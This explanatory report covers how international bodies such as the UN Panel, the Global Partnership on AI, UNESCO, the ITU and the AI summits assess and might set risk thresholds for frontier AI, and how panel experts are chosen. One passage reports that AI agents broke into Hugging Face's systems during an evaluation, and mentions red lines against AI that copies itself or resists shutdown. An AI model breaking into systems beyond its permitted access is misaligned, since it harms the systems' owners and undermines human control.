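# How international expert bodies select and consult on AI risk thresholds

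## What a risk threshold is and why experts are asked to set one

A risk threshold is a limit, set in advance, on how much risk from an activity people will accept before they require further safeguards or stop the activity. Regulators of dangerous industries have used such limits for decades. In US aviation, for example, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) takes this example from the Federal Aviation Administration and examines whether developers and regulators of frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models, could use similar limits. The paper considers large harms, such as cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, terrorists acquiring biological weapons, or AI systems escaping human control. Governments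 have discussed the same question at a series of AI summits since 2023 and have set up international expert panels to supply some of the evidence.

Risk in this field combines the probability of a harm with its severity, most simply by multiplying them. A one-in-a-thousand yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people gives an expected toll of one death a year, the same as an activity that reliably kills one person a year. Many regulators treat those two cases differently, setting one limit for an individual's risk of death and another for accidents that kill many people at once. The second limit is often a line on a graph of accident frequency against number of deaths, drawn so that deadlier accidents must be rarer.

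### Four kinds of threshold

Nobody can yet measure the probability of an AI catastrophe with much confidence, so people also base thresholds on things that are easier to observe. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) defined four kinds of threshold for an OECD survey of experts. The table applies each kind to the danger that a model helps someone obtain a biological weapon.

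| Kind | What it measures | The biological-weapon danger in this form |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Risk threshold | Probability and severity of harm | Releasing the model must not raise the yearly chance that a malicious actor acquires a biological weapon by more than one in 10,000. |
| Capability threshold | What the model can do, usually paired with safeguards | If the model can guide a novice through acquiring a biological weapon, the developer must add specified safeguards before release. |
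| Training compute threshold | The number of computing operations used in training | A developer that spends more than 10^25 operations on training must test the model for serious dangers, biological ones included. |
| Red line | A capability or behaviour that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards | Nobody may build a model that can design a new pandemic pathogen. |

The wording in the last column is illustrative. The one-in-10,000 figure adapts an example from Koessler and colleagues in which a company releases a system and so accepts a 0.01% increase in the risk of such an acquisition. Nobody has proposed it as a limit. Koessler and colleagues advise stating every limit of this type in absolute terms, as the table does, because a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. The 10^25 figure is real and comes from the EU's AI Act.

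Training operations are easy to count, and a developer can forecast the count early, but it gives almost no information about biology. Koessler and colleagues would therefore use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. A test of what the model can do is a more direct measure of the danger, but it leaves out how many people want a biological weapon, how skilled they are, whether they can get access to the model, and how well prepared the rest of society is. A risk threshold accounts for all of these factors, but requires a probability that is very hard to estimate. As a compromise, they advise companies to write down a risk threshold, use it to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and rely mainly on the capability thresholds when deciding whether to train or release a model.

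In practice, developers have mostly set capability thresholds without first setting a risk threshold. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) describes capability thresholds as a stand-in for risk that captures the possibility of harm but often neglects the circumstances that make it more or less likely. OpenAI's safety framework, for example, counts a harm as severe if it kills or injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it attaches no probability to any specific risk. For that reason, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores it 0% on whether it expresses its risk tolerance in fully quantitative terms.

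The vocabulary is also less settled than it looks in the table. Some practitioners use "capability threshold" for the ability alone and treat the safeguards as a response to crossing it. There is no agreed definition of a red line. In an earlier version of its framework, OpenAI used "risk thresholds" for what the definitions above would class as capability thresholds. A reader who finds the phrase in a company's policy should check what the company is measuring.

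Red lines are usually flat prohibitions. In *Say No To Reckless AI*, the campaign group Stop the Race to Replace Humans demands that no developer design an AI system able to copy itself, improve itself autonomously, resist shutdown or control weapons of mass destruction. Such a prohibition is appealing partly because it requires no estimate of probability. But it does require a test for whether a system has the forbidden ability, and someone has to decide how much of the ability counts.

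### A question of fact and a question of value

Suppose a panel concludes that releasing a certain model would raise the yearly chance of a biological attack with 1,000 deaths by one in 100,000. This is a factual claim, and better data or a better understanding of how such attacks happen could show that it is wrong. Whether that increase is too much is a different kind of question, which more knowledge of biology or machine learning will not settle. Two people can accept the same estimate and still disagree because one of them puts more weight on the medical research the model would speed up, or because one of them thinks that nobody should impose even a small risk of mass death on people who had no say.

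Koessler and colleagues break the value judgement into three trade-offs. Someone has to weigh the harms against the benefits, decide how much the cost of safeguards should count, and judge whether, under uncertainty, it is worse to block a safe model or release an unsafe one. These trade-offs depend on older questions, such as how much to value a human life and how much weight to give future generations.

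Risk thresholds in other industries differ widely. Koessler and colleagues cite a survey of safety rules that includes limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people. For the transport of dangerous substances, the UK Health and Safety Commission treats a yearly likelihood of one in 10,000 as unacceptable and one in a million as acceptable. For fixed installations and tunnels, the Swiss Federal Office for the Environment sets these limits at one in a billion and one in 100 billion, which is 100,000 times stricter. Differences between the activities may explain some of the gap, but accident statistics alone could not have produced either pair of numbers.

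A precise figure such as "one in a million" can hide the value judgements behind a threshold. At the AI Action Summit in Paris in 2025, the UK AI Security Institute and the OECD brought together people from AI companies, the EU's AI Office and the nuclear and aviation industries to discuss thresholds. According to the OECD's account of the session, also titled *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, participants acknowledged that thresholds are "laden with value judgements". The account adds that a bias towards quantities can conceal how far this is true of probabilistic thresholds.

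Experts are needed for the factual half, which is difficult because there have been few serious AI incidents, so estimates rest on models and expert judgement. The relevant knowledge is also split between companies, which know what their systems can do and how customers use them, and governments, which have the intelligence on who might misuse them and where society is vulnerable. Some participants in Paris were not persuaded that AI's novelty rules out numerical limits, since nuclear power was also new when its regulators began to discuss them.

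Another reason to bring in outsiders is that a company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to find its risk acceptable. Setting the threshold beforehand removes that temptation but creates a new one, to lower the risk estimate until it falls below the threshold. Koessler and colleagues suggest that regulators could require outside assessors, or could split a risk into steps and assign each step to different people, so that no single assessor controls the final estimate. For a biological attack, separate assessors would judge how much the model helps with coming up with the idea, acquiring the agent, growing it in quantity, preparing it as a weapon and releasing it.

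The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote in its *Preliminary Report* that governments need scientific evidence to govern AI well but may lose the chance to act if they wait until it is conclusive. Setting a threshold in advance is one way to decide early what to do if the evidence later points to danger.

The two judgements cannot be completely separated. For example, a panel estimating how much a new model adds to an existing danger must choose a baseline, which means deciding whether the existing danger includes models that rival companies have already released. This choice is not purely technical, because if every company measures only the risk it adds to that of its rivals' models, each can report a small increase while the total keeps growing. Experts cannot avoid such choices, so it helps if they state which baseline they used and how the answer would change under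 another.

None of this gives experts the right to decide how much harm is acceptable. Koessler and colleagues conclude that regulators are ultimately the most legitimate people to define risk thresholds. They also note that companies already make this decision implicitly each time they train or release a frontier model.

### Assessing, recommending and adopting

Assessing a risk, recommending a threshold and adopting one are different acts that are easily confused. Assessing a risk means saying how likely and how severe a harm is, based on the evidence. Recommending a threshold means proposing a limit and what should happen beyond it, which already involves a value judgement. Adopting a threshold means committing oneself, or those under one's authority, to that limit. A body can be very good at assessing risks and have no mandate to adopt thresholds.

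In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while they were being evaluated. That September, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI concluded in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026) that stopping the incident gives no assurance that humans can reliably keep such agents under control, especially as they become more capable. The panel did not predict a severe loss of control, nor did it treat the uncertainty as reassuring. Governments can learn a good deal about the danger from this assessment, but they still have to decide how much danger to permit.

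That panel (the UN Panel) consists of 40 experts whom the UN General Assembly appointed in February 2026 to assess AI. The International AI Safety Report, which governments commissioned after the first AI summit at Bletchley in 2023 and which Yoshua Bengio chairs, also assesses AI. The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, gathers expert opinion and can recommend policies to governments. The intergovernmental Global Partnership on AI, now joined with the OECD's work, also makes assessments and recommendations. States can discuss the UN Panel's findings at the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026. The Dialogue may lead to recommendations but cannot bind anyone. The General Assembly can adopt a threshold in a resolution, though its resolutions do not generally bind member states. Governments and companies adopt voluntary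 commitments at the AI summits. The European Union can adopt binding law for its member states.

### Has anyone adopted a number?

As of the start of December 2026, no international body had adopted a numerical risk threshold for AI, meaning a stated probability of a stated harm.

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to setting a numerical risk threshold in law. As *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) restates the rule, the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 operations. This threshold is legally in force, but it is set in terms of training compute rather than risk. The United States once had a reporting threshold of 10^26 operations under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025.

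Elsewhere, commitments are stated in words. At the Seoul summit in 2024, governments and companies promised to identify thresholds for severe risks. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) finds that the definitions that followed were largely qualitative or based on capabilities. In November 2026, the US government said that Presidents Trump and Xi had agreed to keep humans involved in major military decisions that use AI. This agreement resembles a red line between two states, but Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither side has explained how it will work.

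Two larger meetings the same month produced plans for a framework. In the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026), dated 9 November, policymakers, researchers and developers committed to establishing a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. President Macron told a second summit, in Bridgetown, Barbados, on 23 November that 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders had signed the call, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*.

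At Bridgetown, UN Secretary-General António Guterres appealed for a multilateral framework for managing AI risks. Press accounts differ on how much he asked for. dpa-AFX quotes him asking states to "begin discussions", while Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) says he urged them to develop the framework within a year. Berliner Zeitung, in *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“*, calls the closing declaration a political call rather than an agreement, and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. According to WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026), Guterres's aims included comparable assessments and common terminology. States would need both before they could apply a shared numerical threshold in the same way.

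Companies have also made proposals. Business Standard's *Is AI development outpacing human control?* reports that on 30 November OpenAI's leaders, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how far superintelligent systems may exceed human abilities, with safeguards in place before systems cross successive thresholds. The British government was at an earlier stage. In *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 10 Downing Street said that the AI Security Institute would publish details of new international standards "for discussion" before the G20 meeting in Miami, and that Britain would seek a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety during its G20 presidency in 2027.

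## Who belongs to the Global Partnership on AI, the UN bodies and the AI summits

States that want to agree on a threshold must first choose a forum, and that choice largely determines who takes part, because few countries belong to every forum on AI. The UN found that only seven countries, all developed, are parties to all the significant international initiatives, according to the World Economic Forum's *The UN has moved to close the gap in AI governance* (2025). A threshold that one group of countries adopts does not formally bind the others, which may include a country whose companies build the most capable models.

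### The Global Partnership on AI

The leaders of France and Canada, Emmanuel Macron and Justin Trudeau, initiated the Global Partnership on AI. It began work in 2020 with 15 founding members, including the United States, India, Japan and the European Union. It is based on the OECD AI Principles, which the OECD adopted in 2019 as the first intergovernmental standard on AI. In *The Future of International Scientific Assessments of AI’s Risks*, Pouget, Dennis and colleagues (2024) report that the partnership had 28 member countries and the EU before it merged with the OECD's AI work.

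The merger followed a failed negotiation. The OECD hosted the partnership's secretariat, the permanent staff who organise its work, under an agreement with France and Canada that ran out in December 2023. Members tried to negotiate a replacement that year but could not, so they extended the old agreement by six months. In March 2024 a working group gave them a choice between moving the secretariat out of the OECD and joining the OECD's AI work while keeping the partnership's name. They chose to join. The partnership's concept note (GPAI, 2024) sets out the terms. Its executive council approved the note on 26 June 2024 and gave ministers two days to object, with silence counting as consent.

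All OECD countries then became members, which brought the total to 44. The OECD names the six members from outside the OECD as Argentina, Brazil, India, Senegal, Serbia and Singapore. Malta and Saudi Arabia joined in February 2026, and the list in the OECD's *About our work, partnerships and governance* now has 46 countries and the EU. China and Russia are not on it, and Senegal is the only African member.

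The concept note promised members outside the OECD an "equal footing", with no distinction between members in any aspect of the partnership's operation. Senegal has the same say as the United States over the work programme, the published reports and the admission of new members. Since members decide by consensus, either can block a decision. Countries that do not already pay into the OECD's core budget now owe EUR 20,000 a year, down from the EUR 54,000 that the old secretariat cost members.

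This equality has limits. The partnership follows the OECD's rules of procedure and financial regulations, and its budget is part of the OECD's overall budget, which OECD members adopt. The merger also reduced the share of member countries from outside the OECD, from six of 28 (about a fifth) to six of 44 (about a seventh). This doesn't take away any country's veto, but it means that proportionally fewer governments from outside the OECD can propose work or argue for it.

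A country that wants to join the Global Partnership on AI must adhere to the OECD's recommendation on AI, show that it actively promotes responsible AI grounded in human rights, and be able to nominate experts. Every member must then consent. Ministers reaffirmed in February 2026 that they want more members "on the basis of shared values", according to an OECD summary (2026). These conditions exclude governments that reject the OECD's values and those that accept them but have few AI specialists to send.

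The partnership's mandate is to promote responsible AI through research, guidance and practical projects. A Council of ministers sets its direction, and a Plenary of member governments meets twice a year to approve work. Businesses, trade unions and civil society groups can speak in the Plenary but have no part in its decisions. More than 500 experts advise the partnership. Member governments nominate them, and the secretariat can invite others to make the group more diverse.

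The Plenary must approve a report before it can carry the partnership's name. Experts may publish other work under a separate, affiliated label once members have had three weeks to comment. So if the partnership's experts recommended a numerical risk threshold, a single member government could prevent the recommendation from being published under the partnership's name.

### The United Nations

The four relevant UN bodies are the UN Panel, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, UNESCO and the International Telecommunication Union (ITU). The General Assembly set up the Panel and the Dialogue together, by consensus, in August 2025. Their mandates are in the General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

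The Panel's 40 members serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They produce one main report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". This wording allows the Panel to assess a risk but seems to rule out recommending a limit. The Panel's co-chairs, Yoshua Bengio and the journalist Maria Ressa, have read it strictly. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that they deliberately made no policy recommendations, arguing that doing so would politicise the Panel's work.

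All 193 UN members may attend the Dialogue without paying a fee or passing an entry test, and companies, academics and civil society groups also take part. It meets once a year for up to two days, alternating between Geneva and New York. The General Assembly gave it no voting procedure. Two co-chairs, one from a developing country and one from a developed country, write a summary of the discussions.

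Neither the Panel nor the Dialogue has a budget of its own. The UN secretariat supports them from existing resources, and the General Assembly has encouraged states, companies, foundations and other donors to add voluntary contributions, which must be public. An AI company could therefore help fund the Panel that assesses its products. The General Assembly also restricted both bodies to non-military AI, so the agreement between Trump and Xi on military decisions is outside their scope.

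The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists delegations from 163 countries, so about 30 UN members sent nobody. *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), a post on the European Journal of International Law's blog, EJIL: Talk!, gives a higher figure of nearly 170 states, and reports more than 4,200 participants. The United States took part at working level, and a White House adviser gave a speech that stressed AI adoption and economic growth.

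Before the meeting, the organisers collected views for six months and received more than 1,500 written submissions. According to IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026), governments were the only group to put capacity-building first, meaning help for countries that lack the computing power, skills and institutions to use and govern AI. Most other groups put safety first. If governments keep these priorities, many will not come to the Dialogue looking for a limit on catastrophic risk.

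The main product of the two days was the co-chairs' summary, which found "emerging convergence" in four areas. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* sets them out:

- AI holds great promise, provided that countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Gaps in computing power, data and skills shape which countries can develop, govern and benefit from AI.
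- Human rights, and the protection of children in particular, need attention throughout the life of an AI system.
- No single government, company or institution can govern AI alone.

None of the four areas of convergence is a limit on risk, and they include none of the red lines that civil society groups had asked the co-chairs to include. The groups wanted bans on biometric mass surveillance, social scoring, manipulative design, AI that applies lethal force, and AI that enhances chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear threats, according to CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue*.

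Governments' statements help explain why the common ground was so general. EJIL: Talk! compared several of them and found that the EU, Australia and Uruguay tied AI to international human rights law, while the statement of the Group of 77 and China, a bloc of more than 130 developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom. Delegations often called for coordination but said very little about which forum should keep AI from becoming a risk to peace or security. EJIL: Talk! saw a real prospect of commitments on only one subject, universal access to the technology.

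At a Brookings discussion later that month, more than one participant called the meeting the first genuine opportunity for governments in the Global South to shape AI governance. Others found it abstract and could not see what would follow. Tanner and colleagues summarise the discussion without naming the speakers.

The second Dialogue will take place in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027. Its co-chairs, the UN ambassadors of Saint Kitts and Nevis and of South Korea, must hold consultations among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for AI governance. The General Assembly may then decide whether the Panel and the Dialogue continue when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, the 2024 agreement that led to both.

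UNESCO and the ITU are much older and have more formal powers. Both are specialised UN agencies with their own founding treaties, budgets and assemblies, and each has more than 190 member states.

UNESCO, the agency for education, science and culture, dates from 1945. Each member has one vote in its General Conference, which meets every two years. A simple majority can adopt a recommendation, which governments must submit to their national authorities but need not obey. A convention needs a two-thirds majority and binds the states that ratify it. In 2021 members adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI under which nobody should use AI systems for social scoring or mass surveillance. That is closer to a red line than anything the Dialogue has produced. Compulsory dues pay for much of UNESCO's work, so the agency will lose funding when the United States leaves, which it has announced it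 will do at the end of December 2026.

The ITU began in 1865 as a telegraph union and now coordinates radio frequencies and technical standards. Member states choose how much to contribute. Companies and universities can also join for a fee and help draft standards, but only states vote at the governing conference. Most of its standards are voluntary. A common standard for testing models could help states apply a shared threshold in the same way. The ITU held a workshop on AI benchmarking in July 2026.

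The ITU also convenes meetings. In 2025 it ran an "AI Governance Dialogue" with 53 UN entities (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025, *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement*). This event is sometimes confused with the General Assembly's separate Dialogue. In July 2026 the ITU launched the AI for Good Global Commission, in which heads of state and government from countries such as Rwanda, Estonia and Singapore sit with UN officials and executives from Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft, Anthropic and other companies. The commission's stated priority is the 2.2 billion people who are offline.

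### The AI summits

The AI summit series has no formal members, founding treaty, permanent secretariat or common budget. The host government chooses the guests, pays most of the bill and steers the drafting of a declaration, which each guest may sign or refuse. The list of signatories is therefore the best guide to who belongs.

| Summit | Who signed | Who held back |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | No major AI power |
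| Seoul, May 2024 | 10 countries and the EU (leaders' declaration); 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement) | China, which joined the ministers' session but did not sign |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries and organisations, including China and India | The US and the UK |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 91 countries and organisations, including the US, the UK and China | None of the three that had held back before |

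The British government invited a small group to Bletchley to discuss the most capable models, and the declaration warned of "serious, even catastrophic, harm". The same governments backed the Safety Report. In Seoul, a still smaller group of mostly wealthy democracies issued the leaders' declaration, while a wider group of ministers endorsed the idea of thresholds for severe risks.

France then invited a wider range of participants and added jobs, sustainability and wider access to AI to the agenda. The British government declined to sign the Paris text, complaining that it lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security. The US also refused to sign, and Vice President JD Vance warned against excessive regulation in his speech. The two governments' objections were quite different, and it would be hard to write a text that met both and still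 committed its signatories to anything.

India's declaration won broad support by asking little of its signatories. More than 100 countries sent representatives to the New Delhi summit, and *Global AI Summit Shows Optimism* (2026) describes a decisive shift from theoretical hazards towards spreading AI's benefits. Fortune (2026) reports that both the US and China endorsed the declaration, which is not binding. Daily Sabah's *Global summit urges ‘secure, trustworthy’ AI but offers no binding steps* (2026) counts 86 countries and two international organisations as initial signatories and finds no concrete commitments in the text. Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala signed within days, bringing the total to 91, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026).

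Switzerland will host the next summit in Geneva in the first half of 2027, and the United Arab Emirates will host the following one in 2028 (Swissinfo, 2026). The Swiss government estimates that the main event will cost about CHF 6 million and has said that sponsors' money will not influence the agenda or the political outcomes. Switzerland is not obliged to return to the thresholds that ministers discussed in Seoul.

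### Three tests of legitimacy

Most of these bodies cannot compel anyone, so their influence depends on whether governments, companies and the public regard them as legitimate. Three common grounds for legitimacy are representation (whether the people who will live with a decision have a say in it), procedure (whether a body works fairly and openly, under rules that nobody can rewrite halfway through) and results (whether its work does any good). Political scientists call these input, throughput and output legitimacy, following Fritz Scharpf and Vivien Schmidt.

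| Body | Representation | Procedure | Results on AI risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Global Partnership on AI | 46 countries and the EU; no China, one African country | Clear written rules; any member can block; governments approve reports | Shared principles, reports and guidance; no numerical limit |
| UN Panel | 40 individuals from all five UN regional groups | Members must disclose conflicts of interest; governments do not approve the findings | A preliminary report and a finding on loss of control; no recommendations |
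| UN Dialogue | Open to 193 states; 163 countries attended | Open to many groups, but two co-chairs write the summary | Four areas of general agreement |
| UNESCO | Almost every state; the US is leaving | One vote per state; a majority can adopt a recommendation | A non-binding recommendation against social scoring and mass surveillance |
| ITU | Almost every state, with companies as non-voting members | Long-established rules for making standards | Standards work and meetings; no limit on risk |
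| AI summits | From 29 signatories at Bletchley to 91 at New Delhi | The host decides who comes and what they discuss | The Safety Report; voluntary pledges to set thresholds |

The summits have the weakest procedures of these bodies, because each host can change the guests and the subject. They have still done more about thresholds than any other body in the table, including those with fuller membership and better rules. The Safety Report and the Seoul promises to identify thresholds both came out of summits, though these are modest results.

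Counting member states is only a rough test of representation. The submissions to the Dialogue are a reminder of this, because governments' priorities differed from those of most other groups. A body could represent every government in the world and still misjudge what people want. (The submissions cannot settle what people do want either, because the respondents chose themselves.)

How much each test should count depends on whether the body is assessing a risk or adopting a threshold. Procedure probably matters most for assessing a risk. An estimate of how much a model helps someone make a biological weapon can be just as accurate when few countries appointed the experts, provided that they were competent, had no stake in the answer and looked at the right evidence. Representation still helps, since a narrow group may overlook harms that occur elsewhere. Representation matters more for adopting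 a threshold, because that is a value judgement on behalf of everyone exposed to the danger. By these tests, the UN Panel is well placed to assess risks. The Global Partnership on AI could recommend a threshold to its own members, but it would have a weak claim to set one for Africa or China.

### Do small clubs act faster?

Governments commissioned the Safety Report at Bletchley in November 2023 and had an interim version six months later. UN members agreed to create a scientific panel in September 2024 and waited 22 months for its preliminary report. These dates seem at first to support the common view that small groups of countries act faster than universal bodies, though universal bodies are also said to win wider acceptance.

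But governments took 17 of the 22 months to negotiate the Panel's terms and appoint its members. The 40 experts then wrote the report in about five months, slightly less time than the Safety Report's interim version took. Universal membership delayed the start, but there is no sign here that it slowed the scientific work.

A small membership does not guarantee speed either. The Global Partnership on AI had 29 members in 2023, counting the EU, and they could not agree on how to keep hosting its secretariat. The Safety Report started fast largely because one government was in charge. Pouget and colleagues point out that Britain set the report's procedures unilaterally and gave the chair full editorial control. The decision rule seems to matter at least as much as the number of members, since even a group of 29 can stall when everyone must agree.

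Newer clubs support the claim better. The US launched Pax Silica, an initiative to secure supply chains for chips, AI and rare earths, in December 2025, and it had 24 signatories by the following June. China proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization in July 2025, and a year later 29 countries had signed the agreement to establish it. Both clubs recruited quickly, but from different parts of the world. Participants in the Brookings discussion noted that the Chinese organisation had no Western members and few African ones, and several worried that the two clubs would deepen the split in AI governance between American and Chinese camps.

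For some thresholds, an agreement between just the US and China might be the most effective. According to the UN Panel's preliminary report, the US has roughly 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China has 15%, so a threshold that both governments enforced would cover about 90% of that capacity. Adding the other 191 UN members would bring in much less computing power, but the agreement would then include nearly all the people whom an accident or attack could harm. It would therefore be a mistake to decide membership by computing power alone.

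The second half of the claim, that universal bodies win wider acceptance, is harder to test because no universal body has yet asked its members to accept a burdensome commitment on AI. The Dialogue's points of agreement create no obligations. UNESCO's recommendation includes a prohibition, but China, which runs one of the world's largest surveillance systems, adopted it. A government can evidently accept such a text without changing much. The United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time.

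The summits also suggest that wide acceptance may depend more on how little a text demands than on how many countries took part. China signed the Bletchley declaration but did not join a later, more specific statement in Seoul. The New Delhi declaration, which has no concrete commitments, received the most signatures. It seems plausible that a strict numerical threshold could still attract more support if the General Assembly endorsed it than if it came from a club of rich countries, but nobody has tried this.

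Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, suggested in Geneva that states need not choose between the two approaches. Donmez (2026), in *UN urges faster action to protect children from AI harm*, quotes her telling governments and companies not to wait for all 193 members to agree on a structure for global governance. She argued that groups of countries from different regions could move first, as they had on climate change and human rights. She was speaking about protecting children, which a country can usefully do alone. Acting alone is less effective when setting a threshold for the most capable models, because a dangerous model that one country forbids can still do harm there if a developer releases it from another.

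### Carnegie's case for two assessments

In July 2024 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Oxford's AI Governance Initiative held a workshop on how the world should assess AI's risks. In a paper published the following month, Pouget and colleagues concluded that no single institution can resolve the tension between producing assessments quickly and getting them accepted.

The paper identifies several conflicts. Many governments care more about missing AI's benefits than about risks from advanced systems, so a report only on those risks may not win their support. A report on everything would be slower and would give governments more to disagree about. Governments more readily accept findings they helped draft, but their involvement takes time and can soften the conclusions. Peer review makes a report more reliable, but much of the newest evidence is proprietary or has not been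 peer reviewed.

Pouget and colleagues therefore proposed two reports. The UN would run a broad one on AI's risks and benefits over a cycle of several years, and scientists and governments would write it together. They modeled this report on the work of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), where representatives of 195 governments approve the summary for policymakers line by line and a full assessment usually takes five to seven years. Independent scientists would write the other report, on advanced AI alone, at least once a year, and governments would do little more than endorse the questions.

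They wanted the annual report to have a permanent home outside the UN. They compared three candidates on competence, independence, resistance to political disputes and global inclusion:

- The OECD scored highest on competence, but its reputation as a club of rich nations counted against it.
- The network of government AI safety institutes scored well on resistance to political disputes and badly on inclusion.
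- The International Science Council, a non-governmental federation of scientific bodies, scored well on independence and inclusion but had less certain funding.

The two reports would inform each other through formal agreements and shared advisers, without either delaying the other. If only one report were possible, they thought a UN-led scientific report would probably be best.

The UN General Assembly instead created a panel of scientists who report every year and need no government's approval for their findings. This is closer to the UN's committee on atomic radiation, a model that Pouget and colleagues thought would work less well for AI. They had warned that a purely scientific process under the UN could dilute the content on AI risks without gaining the legitimacy that comes from involving governments. The Safety Report has also continued, so there are now two assessments, but scientists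 lead both. Bengio chairs one and co-chairs the other.

The UN's High-level Advisory Body on AI, a group of experts appointed by the Secretary-General, had already proposed a different design in September 2024. It recommended a single panel that would publish an annual report, with shorter digests in between. In effect, more frequent publications would address the concern about speed without a second institution.

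Events so far partly support the critics of a slow, government-approved report. The UN Panel's preliminary report found that the length of software task that AI agents can handle doubles roughly every four to seven months. At that rate, it would double at least eight times during a five-year IPCC cycle, and the finished report would describe systems no longer in use. The fear of dilution looks weaker than it did in 2024. Participants in the Brookings discussion credited the Panel's report with extending the UN's account of AI beyond capacity-building to safety and security, and the Panel has since published its finding on loss of control.

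Having two reports also has a drawback that the proposal did not anticipate. The Brookings participants saw the Safety Report and the UN Panel converging on a shared set of issues, including biosecurity risks and disruption to labour markets. Agreement between two groups strengthens a conclusion if they are independent, but it is weaker evidence when the same person leads both and they review much the same literature.

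Carnegie's strongest point is that a government that has approved a summary line by line will find it awkward to disown the findings later. No government has approved the UN Panel's findings in that way, so any state negotiating a threshold could reject the estimate of the risk before the talks turned to how much risk to accept. IPCC-style approval would make that harder, though critics say the IPCC's search for compromise has made some of its predictions too optimistic. In the consultations for the May 2027 Dialogue, governments will negotiate priorities for AI governance, not the Panel's evidence.

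## How panel members are nominated, vetted and appointed

Governments do not approve the UN Panel's findings, so their best chance to influence its work is during the selection of its members. The selection matters for thresholds because an estimate of AI risk depends heavily on the judgement of the people who make it. A government or company that dislikes the estimate will probably start by asking who those people are and who pays them.

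International bodies have chosen AI experts in different ways. The UN held an open competition and put a list of 40 names to a vote of its member states. For the Safety Report, governments nominated advisers and the chair picked the writers. The European Commission held a competition for a panel of 60 that helps enforce the AI Act, and made the final choice itself.

### The UN's open competition

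In the resolution that created the Panel, the UN General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to publish selection criteria, invite applications and recommend 40 people for the Assembly to appoint. He had to look for outstanding expertise in AI and related fields, a range of disciplines, and regional and gender balance. He also had to consider candidates from countries at different levels of technological development and give "due consideration" to government nominees. No more than two members may share a nationality or an affiliation, so the 40 must come from at least 20 countries. UN employees cannot serve.

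The United Nations' *Open Call for Candidates* ran from 25 September to 31 October 2025. It covered fields from robotics and machine learning to international law, and included the assessment of AI's risks and opportunities. Applicants filled in an online form and emailed a CV of up to three pages, in English. Panel members receive no pay.

Anyone could apply directly, but some candidates went through a national check first. The University of Setif's *Call for Applications* required researchers at the Algerian university to submit their files there by 20 October for a "national validation step" before applying to the UN. The resolution neither required nor prohibited such a step, which a government could use to narrow the pool of candidates before the UN saw any names.

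More than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied, and about one in 65 was appointed. Guterres said in *Statement by the Secretary-General upon the appointment of the members* that the ITU, UNESCO and the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies reviewed the candidates independently, but all three belong to the UN system, so this was not an outside review. In its public account of the selection, the United Nations gives the criteria and the number of applicants but does not explain how the reviewers ranked candidates or how much weight they gave to government nominations.

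The Secretary-General's list had 19 women and 21 men. The members named in the United Nations' *Panel Members* include Sonia Livingstone, who studies children's rights in digital settings at the London School of Economics; Qinghua Lu, a research director at Australia's national science agency, CSIRO; and Vukosi Marivate, a data scientist at the University of Pretoria who co-founded the company Lelapa AI. This variety suits a panel that must cover AI's benefits and social effects as well as its dangers, but it also means that probably only a minority of the members have experience estimating the likelihood of a catastrophe.

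### The vote on 12 February 2026

The General Assembly had created the Panel without a vote, but the United States requested a recorded vote on its members. The United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members* reports 117 votes in favour and two against, from the United States and Paraguay. Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The terms of all 40 experts began that day and end on 11 February 2029.

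The American representative called the Panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. According to an Associated Press report in the Inquirer, the representative also criticised "the nontransparent way" in which the UN had chosen the panel, and said that her government would not cede authority over AI to bodies that authoritarian regimes might influence.

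The complaint about transparency has some basis, because the UN has explained little about how its reviewers narrowed 2,600 candidates to 40. The complaint about authority is weaker, because the Panel cannot set rules for anyone.

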